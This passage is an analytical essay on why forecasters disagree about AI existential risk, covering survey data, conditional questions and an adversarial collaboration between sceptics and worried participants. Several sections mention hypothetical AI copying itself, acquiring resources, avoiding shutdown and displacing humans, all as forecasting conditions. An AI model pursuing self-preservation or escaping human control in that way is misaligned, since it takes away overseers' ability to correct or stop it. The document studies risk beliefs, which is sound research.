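One study did ask the same people about risk twice, though only about an hour apart. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a short talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he co-wrote. The physicist Greg Kestin then raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after the event and matched the responses of 89 people who answered both times.

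Before the event, the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, was 50.5%. Afterwards it was 56.9%. Most people gave the same answer twice, while 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The change depended on how much they had already heard about the subject:

| Prior familiarity | People | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | +12 points |
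| A moderate amount | 31 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | −4 points |

Someone who has already heard an argument has little reason to change their mind when they hear it again, so the smaller changes among knowledgeable listeners are not a sign of closed minds. The fall among the experts came from only two people.

Kestin and Soares calculate that the data are 3,734 times more likely if people tended to move upwards than if they were equally likely to move either way. That is strong evidence that the answers shifted, but it doesn't show that the arguments caused the shift. Listeners may have raised their answers to please a speaker they had just spent an hour with. The survey was anonymous, which should have reduced this pressure. A comparison group that attended a talk on another subject would have helped to measure what remained.

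The audience had also chosen to come to a talk about extinction and started with estimates far above those of most AI researchers, so it probably included few people like Joan.

The survey had no question about capability either. A listener who became more worried might have decided that AGI would come sooner, that it would be harder to control, or both. Kestin and Soares told people to assume that AI companies would carry on largely unimpeded, but each listener still had to guess how capable the companies' AI would become.

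## What "suppose AGI arrives by 2035" questions reveal

The listeners at Harvard had to guess how capable AI would become before they could say how dangerous it was. A question that begins "suppose AGI arrives by 2035" gives everyone the same assumption about capability. If someone who thinks AGI by 2035 is nearly impossible and someone who thinks it nearly certain both suppose that it happens, any remaining disagreement should be about how dangerous it would be.

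The question is awkward for anyone who doubts AGI because the doubt is comforting. Once Joan supposes that AGI is close, she can't cite its distance as a reason for a low risk estimate. If she has been honest, she should answer about 10%, her conditional risk estimate. If she needs a low number, she has to find another justification on the spot.

Interviewers can easily expect too large a rise in someone's risk estimate, though. Joan's former colleague Peter gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving by 2035 and a 50% chance by 2100. He thinks AGI would carry a 2% risk whenever it arrived, and he sees no danger from weaker AI, so his risk estimate for 2100 is 1%. If he supposes that AGI arrives by 2035, that estimate should rise only to 2%.

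Supposing that AGI arrives by 2035 should raise Peter's risk estimate from 1% to 2%, not to 20%. The supposition turns a 5% chance into a certainty, a twentyfold increase, but multiplying his whole 1% by twenty would be a mistake because most of it comes from AGI arriving later. AGI by 2035 contributes 5% × 2%, or 0.1%, and AGI between then and 2100 contributes 45% × 2%, or 0.9%. He could coherently answer 20% only if he thought that AGI arriving after 2035 would be perfectly safe.

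The twentyfold increase is correct if the question is instead about the risk of a catastrophe by 2035. If any catastrophe would follow AGI almost immediately, Peter's estimate of that risk is 0.1%, and supposing AGI arrives by 2035 should raise it to 2%. An interviewer therefore has to specify a date for AGI and a date for the catastrophe.

### Three answers that look evasive

Joan might refuse to answer, saying that AGI won't arrive by 2035 and there is no point in pretending it will. Refusing would spare her from saying 10%. But it is also hard to suppose something that seems nearly impossible, because so much else would have to be different. She doesn't know whether to imagine a sudden breakthrough or steady progress, or one company with AGI or fifty.

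In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked people on both sides dozens of conditional questions. They admit that their own team often finds such questions difficult. One worried participant, whom they call Wesley, objected that an answer depended so much on who would judge the event that his forecast was "essentially meaningless". An interviewer can help by filling in the details, and if Joan still rejects every version, her refusal looks more suspicious.

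She might instead accept the supposition but weaken it, by imagining an "AGI" that passes exams but can't organise a delivery. A sceptic called James did something similar when the project asked him to imagine evaluators finding that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. He pointed out that the AI might only barely have these abilities, that it need not harm anyone or be able to improve itself, and that people would probably respond with better safeguards.

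James was right that the question allowed all this, and a person who thinks dangerous AI is unlikely should expect a mild version of the event. Suppose everyone agrees that the risk of catastrophe would be 0.1% after a bare pass on the evaluators' tests and 10% after a convincing one. A sceptic who thinks 95% of passes would be bare should answer about 0.6%. Someone who expects half to be convincing should answer about 5%, though the two would agree on the risk once they saw the result.

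The third suspicious response is to give the same estimate whatever the question supposes. The project's data files, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, include the example of Eve, who put the risk of catastrophe at 3%. She gave a 15% chance that AI would play a part in most of the costliest cyberattacks before 2030 and that a security breach would kill or injure at least a hundred people. Her estimate of the risk if this happened was still 3%. She may simply have thought that cyberattacks reveal little about extinction.

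Joan would be harder to excuse if she still said 1% after supposing that AGI arrives by 2035. Her belief that AGI is far off couldn't then explain her low estimate. She might be repeating the only number she has ever thought about, so the interviewer should point out the conflict and let her try again. Someone who already gives AGI a 90% chance by 2100 has a better excuse for not changing their estimate, because supposing that it arrives by then should raise a 1% risk estimate only to 1.1%.

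A participant who gives the same number every time will always pass a check for contradictions. Rosenberg and colleagues checked 647 sets of answers and dropped only 13. Six were still contradictory after the participants had a chance to revise them, and seven implied that catastrophe was impossible or certain if the event didn't happen. The low failure rate is therefore weak evidence that participants thought carefully about their answers.

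### Eight weeks of argument

The project ran in April and May 2023 as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Eleven of the 22 participants were sceptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament. Nine of these sceptics were superforecasters. The other eleven participants were safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI, and the organisers expected them to put the chance above 10%. Open Philanthropy funded the project and helped to find them.

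Participants forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. A collapse counted as unrecoverable if it kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. Both groups read, argued on a forum, and met in pairs on video calls, where they had to summarise each other's views.

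| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Worried group | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The debate did little to produce even this slight convergence. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to respond to AI risk after GPT-4 came out. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg and Karger, 2025), a later article on the project in the journal *Risk Analysis*, has a subtitle about "the limits of adversarial collaboration".

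By the end, each group could summarise the other's best arguments well, so unfamiliarity with those arguments doesn't explain the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much of the gap comes from explicit arguments, from worldviews that are hard to put into words, and from motives, for which they cite Kunda.

### Powerful AI and AI in charge

Doubt about AGI doesn't explain the gap either, at least under a definition close to the one used here. The project defined "powerful AI" as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median sceptic gave it a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and the median worried participant gave it 88%.

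Dividing the risk estimates by these forecasts suggests a conditional risk of 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the worried group. But the person with the median forecast may not be the person with the median risk estimate. Suppose three people see no danger from weaker AI and give these answers:

| | Capability forecast | Risk estimate | Conditional risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 10% | 1% | 10% |
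| Second person | 90% | 0.9% | 1% |
| Third person | 95% | 19% | 20% |

The median forecast is 90% and the median risk estimate is 1%, so dividing them gives 1.1%. The actual median conditional risk is 10%.

The ranges allow a safer comparison. At least half of the sceptics gave powerful AI a 90% chance or more, and no sceptic's final risk estimate was above 2%, so that half's estimates imply a risk of at most about 2.2% if powerful AI arrives. Every worried participant's final risk estimate was 2.4% or higher. If they thought powerful AI at least as dangerous as weaker AI, their estimates imply a risk at least that high if powerful AI arrives. On that assumption, at least half of the sceptics thought powerful AI less dangerous than any of the worried participants did.

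Capability seems to matter much more under a stronger definition. Participants also estimated when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 among worried participants and 2450 among sceptics. Three sceptics said it would never happen.

The sceptics expected such a long delay after powerful AI partly because they thought many important tasks would still need people, as happened with self-driving cars, and that robots would improve more slowly than software. They also doubted that society would put the technology to full use. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that by 2100 powerful AI would exist but not be widely used, compared with 4% for the worried group.

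But displacement depends on whether people keep control of AI as well as on how capable it is, so someone who expects people to keep control will give a late date even if they think AI will be very capable. We also can't put a date into the formula for the risk estimate. The median sceptic's answer of 2450 shows only that they think displacement by 2100 is less likely than not, which could mean a probability of 40% or 0.4%. A question asking the sceptics to suppose that AI displaces humans by 2045 would have helped, but the project's list of questions doesn't include one.

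### Why the sceptics expected humanity to survive

In the final survey, the sceptics mostly gave reasons to think that even very capable AI wouldn't cause extinction:

- Many things would have to go wrong in a short time.
- Some people would probably survive almost any attack, because humans live in so many remote places.
- The arguments for catastrophe are mostly theoretical.
- An AI could have countless goals, and few of them require killing everyone.
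- People would notice the danger and respond.

The worried group reversed the first argument, saying that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. On one call, Wesley pressed a sceptic called Blake on this. Blake accepted that AI capable of causing extinction might arrive this century, and suspected that the safeguards would be "haphazard and partially effective". Yet he put the risk at about one in a thousand, and Wesley couldn't see how these views were consistent.

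These estimates can be consistent if failed safeguards are unlikely enough to lead to extinction. If Blake gave such AI a 20% chance of arriving and safeguards a 50% chance of failing, he would have to put the chance that the failure led to extinction at 1% to get an overall risk of 0.1% (20% × 50% × 1%). A moderator described Blake as thinking the world is so complex that most of the probability belongs to outcomes nobody has thought of, and Blake agreed that this might be fair. Wesley asked why people should survive in nearly all of those outcomes.

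People like Blake accept that powerful AI is coming, so motivated dismissal doesn't describe them well. Wishful thinking could still have made them confident that people would survive it.

But the sceptics didn't sound reassured by their own estimates. One called Gus wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Blake thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity in the same way as to a 25% chance.

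The two groups also gave much closer answers about a wider range of harms over 1,000 years. These included AI causing extinction, halving the population, and leaving people in the median country rating their lives below 4 out of 10.

| Period | Sceptics' median | Worried group's median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

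Someone who generally saw AI as harmless would be unlikely to give outcomes like these a 30% chance. The sceptics did place most of the danger after 2100, when nearly everyone alive today will be dead, and wanting their own families to be safe could have led them to do that. But they also had an honest reason, because they expected most large changes to take a long time.

### Saying in advance what would count

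The participants also said how they would respond if particular events happened by 2030, so we can check later whether they respond as they predicted. The table shows each group's median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100. Participants gave the estimates that assume the event happened, and the researchers calculated the others from participants' remaining answers.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics, if it happens | Sceptics, if not | Worried group, if it happens | Worried group, if not |
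|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI reliably writes more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs | 0.12% | 0.12% | 25% | 16% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | 0.12% | 0.10% | 20% | 23.75% |
| AI forecasts better than the median of ten superforecasters | 0.20% | 0.10% | 26% | 21% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1.0% | 0.10% | 25% | 22.78% |
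| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 1.0% | 0.02% | 28% | 16.67% |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their estimates | 0.10% | 0.10% | 6% | 32.39% |

The condition about mathematics now appears to be met. It required AI to supply the key parts of a solution to the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or one of the Millennium Prize problems, and a panel was to decide whether it had. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that OpenAI's AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem.

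In 2023, the median sceptic said that AI solving the mathematics problem would make the risk 0.12% instead of 0.10%. A sceptic from that group who barely changes their estimate after such a solution is therefore being consistent with that forecast, though a critic might suspect motivated reasoning. The worried group didn't treat a solution as a warning sign either, since their median was slightly lower if AI solved the problem.

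A sceptic who never said what would change their mind can't appeal to a commitment that other people made. The commitment also covers only a single event, and the researchers didn't ask how people would respond if several surprises happened together. Someone who expected one famous proof by 2030 could reasonably be more impressed by several in 2026.

Other commitments could soon be tested. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reported a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems. If AI goes on to meet the project's standard, the median sceptic should double their estimate to 0.20%. If evaluators find all three dangerous abilities by the end of 2030, a sceptic who stays at 0.1% will probably be breaking a commitment, because nine of the eleven said they would become more worried. One, called Kim, would go from 0.02% to 5%.

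The sceptics gave that finding only a 1% chance, compared with 25% for the worried group. Yet they gave AI a 20% chance of solving one of the mathematics problems, twice the worried group's figure, and a 70% chance of mastering code, compared with 65%. Both motivated dismissal and a general attitude predict low forecasts for dangerous abilities in particular. But the abilities may not be equally difficult, and the finding would also require evaluators to run a risky test, which is partly why a worried participant called Ume gave it only a 6% chance.

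Sceptics would change their minds only after events they considered very unlikely, but this isn't in itself a sign of motivated reasoning. The rules of probability require it of anyone with a low estimate. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't give more than a 10% chance to later putting it at 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already accounts for the whole 0.1%.

This limits how much the answer to any single question can narrow the disagreement. For a typical pair of opponents, learning whether AI had the dangerous abilities would close only about 5% of the gap between their risk estimates on average. Most of that would come from worried people lowering their estimates if evaluators didn't find those abilities.

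Each side also said it would respond if people it trusted changed their minds. The median sceptic would raise their estimate to 1% if superforecasters became worried, but wouldn't change it if safety researchers became calmer. Gus said the researchers seemed to think very differently from him, so he wasn't sure he should follow them. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly assumed that people they trusted would have seen good new evidence, though some may have been following their peers.

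People don't always behave as they predict. Worried participants often expected new AI policies to make little difference, but some lowered their estimates when governments began to pay attention. Answers also changed with the time people spent on them. The project asked twice about two AI disasters, one larger than the other. The worried group's median conditional estimate was 37% when participants had about ten minutes and 17% when they had about an hour, although not all the same people answered both times. An advance commitment is therefore more useful if the person has taken time to think about it and written down their reasons.

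### What a supposition changes

"Suppose AGI arrives by 2035" can mean two things. On the causal reading, Joan imagines adding AGI to the world as she understands it and asks what it would do. On the evidential reading, she imagines learning that AGI had arrived, and therefore that she had been wrong about how hard it is to build.

Suppose Joan thinks there is a 90% chance that intelligence is hard to build. In that case, she thinks AGI can't arrive by 2035, but would carry a 1% risk if it somehow did. She gives a 10% chance to intelligence being easy to build, in which case AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2035 and would carry an 11% risk. If she reads "suppose AGI arrives by 2035" causally, she keeps her 90% and 10% and answers 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11%, or 2%. If she reads it evidentially, she takes AGI's arrival as proof that intelligence is easy to build and answers 11%. Both answers are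 coherent, so an interviewer who doesn't say which reading they mean could mistake a difference of interpretation for evasion.

Rosenberg and colleagues think most of their participants used the evidential reading. For example, a law requiring safety tests might make AI safer, but a forecaster who learned that Congress had passed one might become more worried, because something alarming had probably happened first.

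The clearest disagreement of this kind was over explosive economic growth, which the project defined as the world economy growing by more than 15% in a year by 2070. Supposing that it happened, ten participants raised their risk estimates, eight lowered them and four left them unchanged. The split ran through both groups:

| | Higher risk | Lower risk | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 5 | 2 | 4 |
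| Worried group | 5 | 6 | 0 |

Two worried participants reasoned in opposite directions. Vincent put the risk at 60% if explosive growth occurred and 13.9% if it didn't, because an AI that could transform the economy would probably also be powerful enough to destroy humanity. Stella put it at 1% with such growth and 19.8% without it. She had noticed that the question excluded anything produced by AI outside human control, so growth that met its definition would show that people had learned to control very powerful AI.

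Stella's answer shows why a lower risk estimate after supposing great progress isn't necessarily wishful thinking. She was already worried, and the question's wording gave her good evidence of safety. Ume reasoned similarly about the dangerous abilities. He would have lowered his risk estimate from 60% to 3% if evaluators found them, because he thought only an AI friendly to humans would reveal them. If Joan gave an answer like that, a critic would probably call it an excuse.

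### Giving everyone the same scenario

Researchers can leave less room for interpretation by describing the supposed future in detail. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues did this in a survey about the American economy, reported in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). According to Wladawsky-Berger (2026), 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public took part between October 2025 and February 2026.

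The survey described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms everyone at many tasks and runs businesses as well as a competent chief executive, while robots do nearly all household and industrial jobs faster than people. It would be hard for a respondent to read that as merely a chatbot that passes exams. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's essay summarising the results, reports that economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average. They gave moderate or rapid progress a combined 61%, almost the same as the AI experts' 62%.

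In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median respondent in every group expected the economy to grow by 2.5% a year, which is faster than official forecasts but far from explosive. That figure could reflect doubt that AI would improve quickly or doubt that it would change the economy much, and the separate forecasts for each scenario help to show which.

InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* gives the economists' forecasts for the share of adults who will be working or looking for work in 2050. The share was 62.6% in 2025. Their median forecast was 59.2% after slow AI progress and 55.0% after rapid progress, a difference of 4.2 points. Under rapid progress alone, their range of uncertainty ran from 45.5% to 61.0%, so even if they knew rapid progress was coming, they would still be very unsure how it would affect employment.

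The closest equivalent for catastrophe is the institute's 2026 survey, in which the median expert's estimate for 2050 was five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. We would expect this if people's risk estimates depended partly on their capability forecasts. To see whether the same is true of people who doubt AGI, researchers would need to report the answers of those who gave rapid progress the lowest probability. If that group's estimates also rose about fivefold, doubt about capability would partly explain why they see little risk. Researchers should ask them why they think rapid progress would be safe if their estimates hardly changed.
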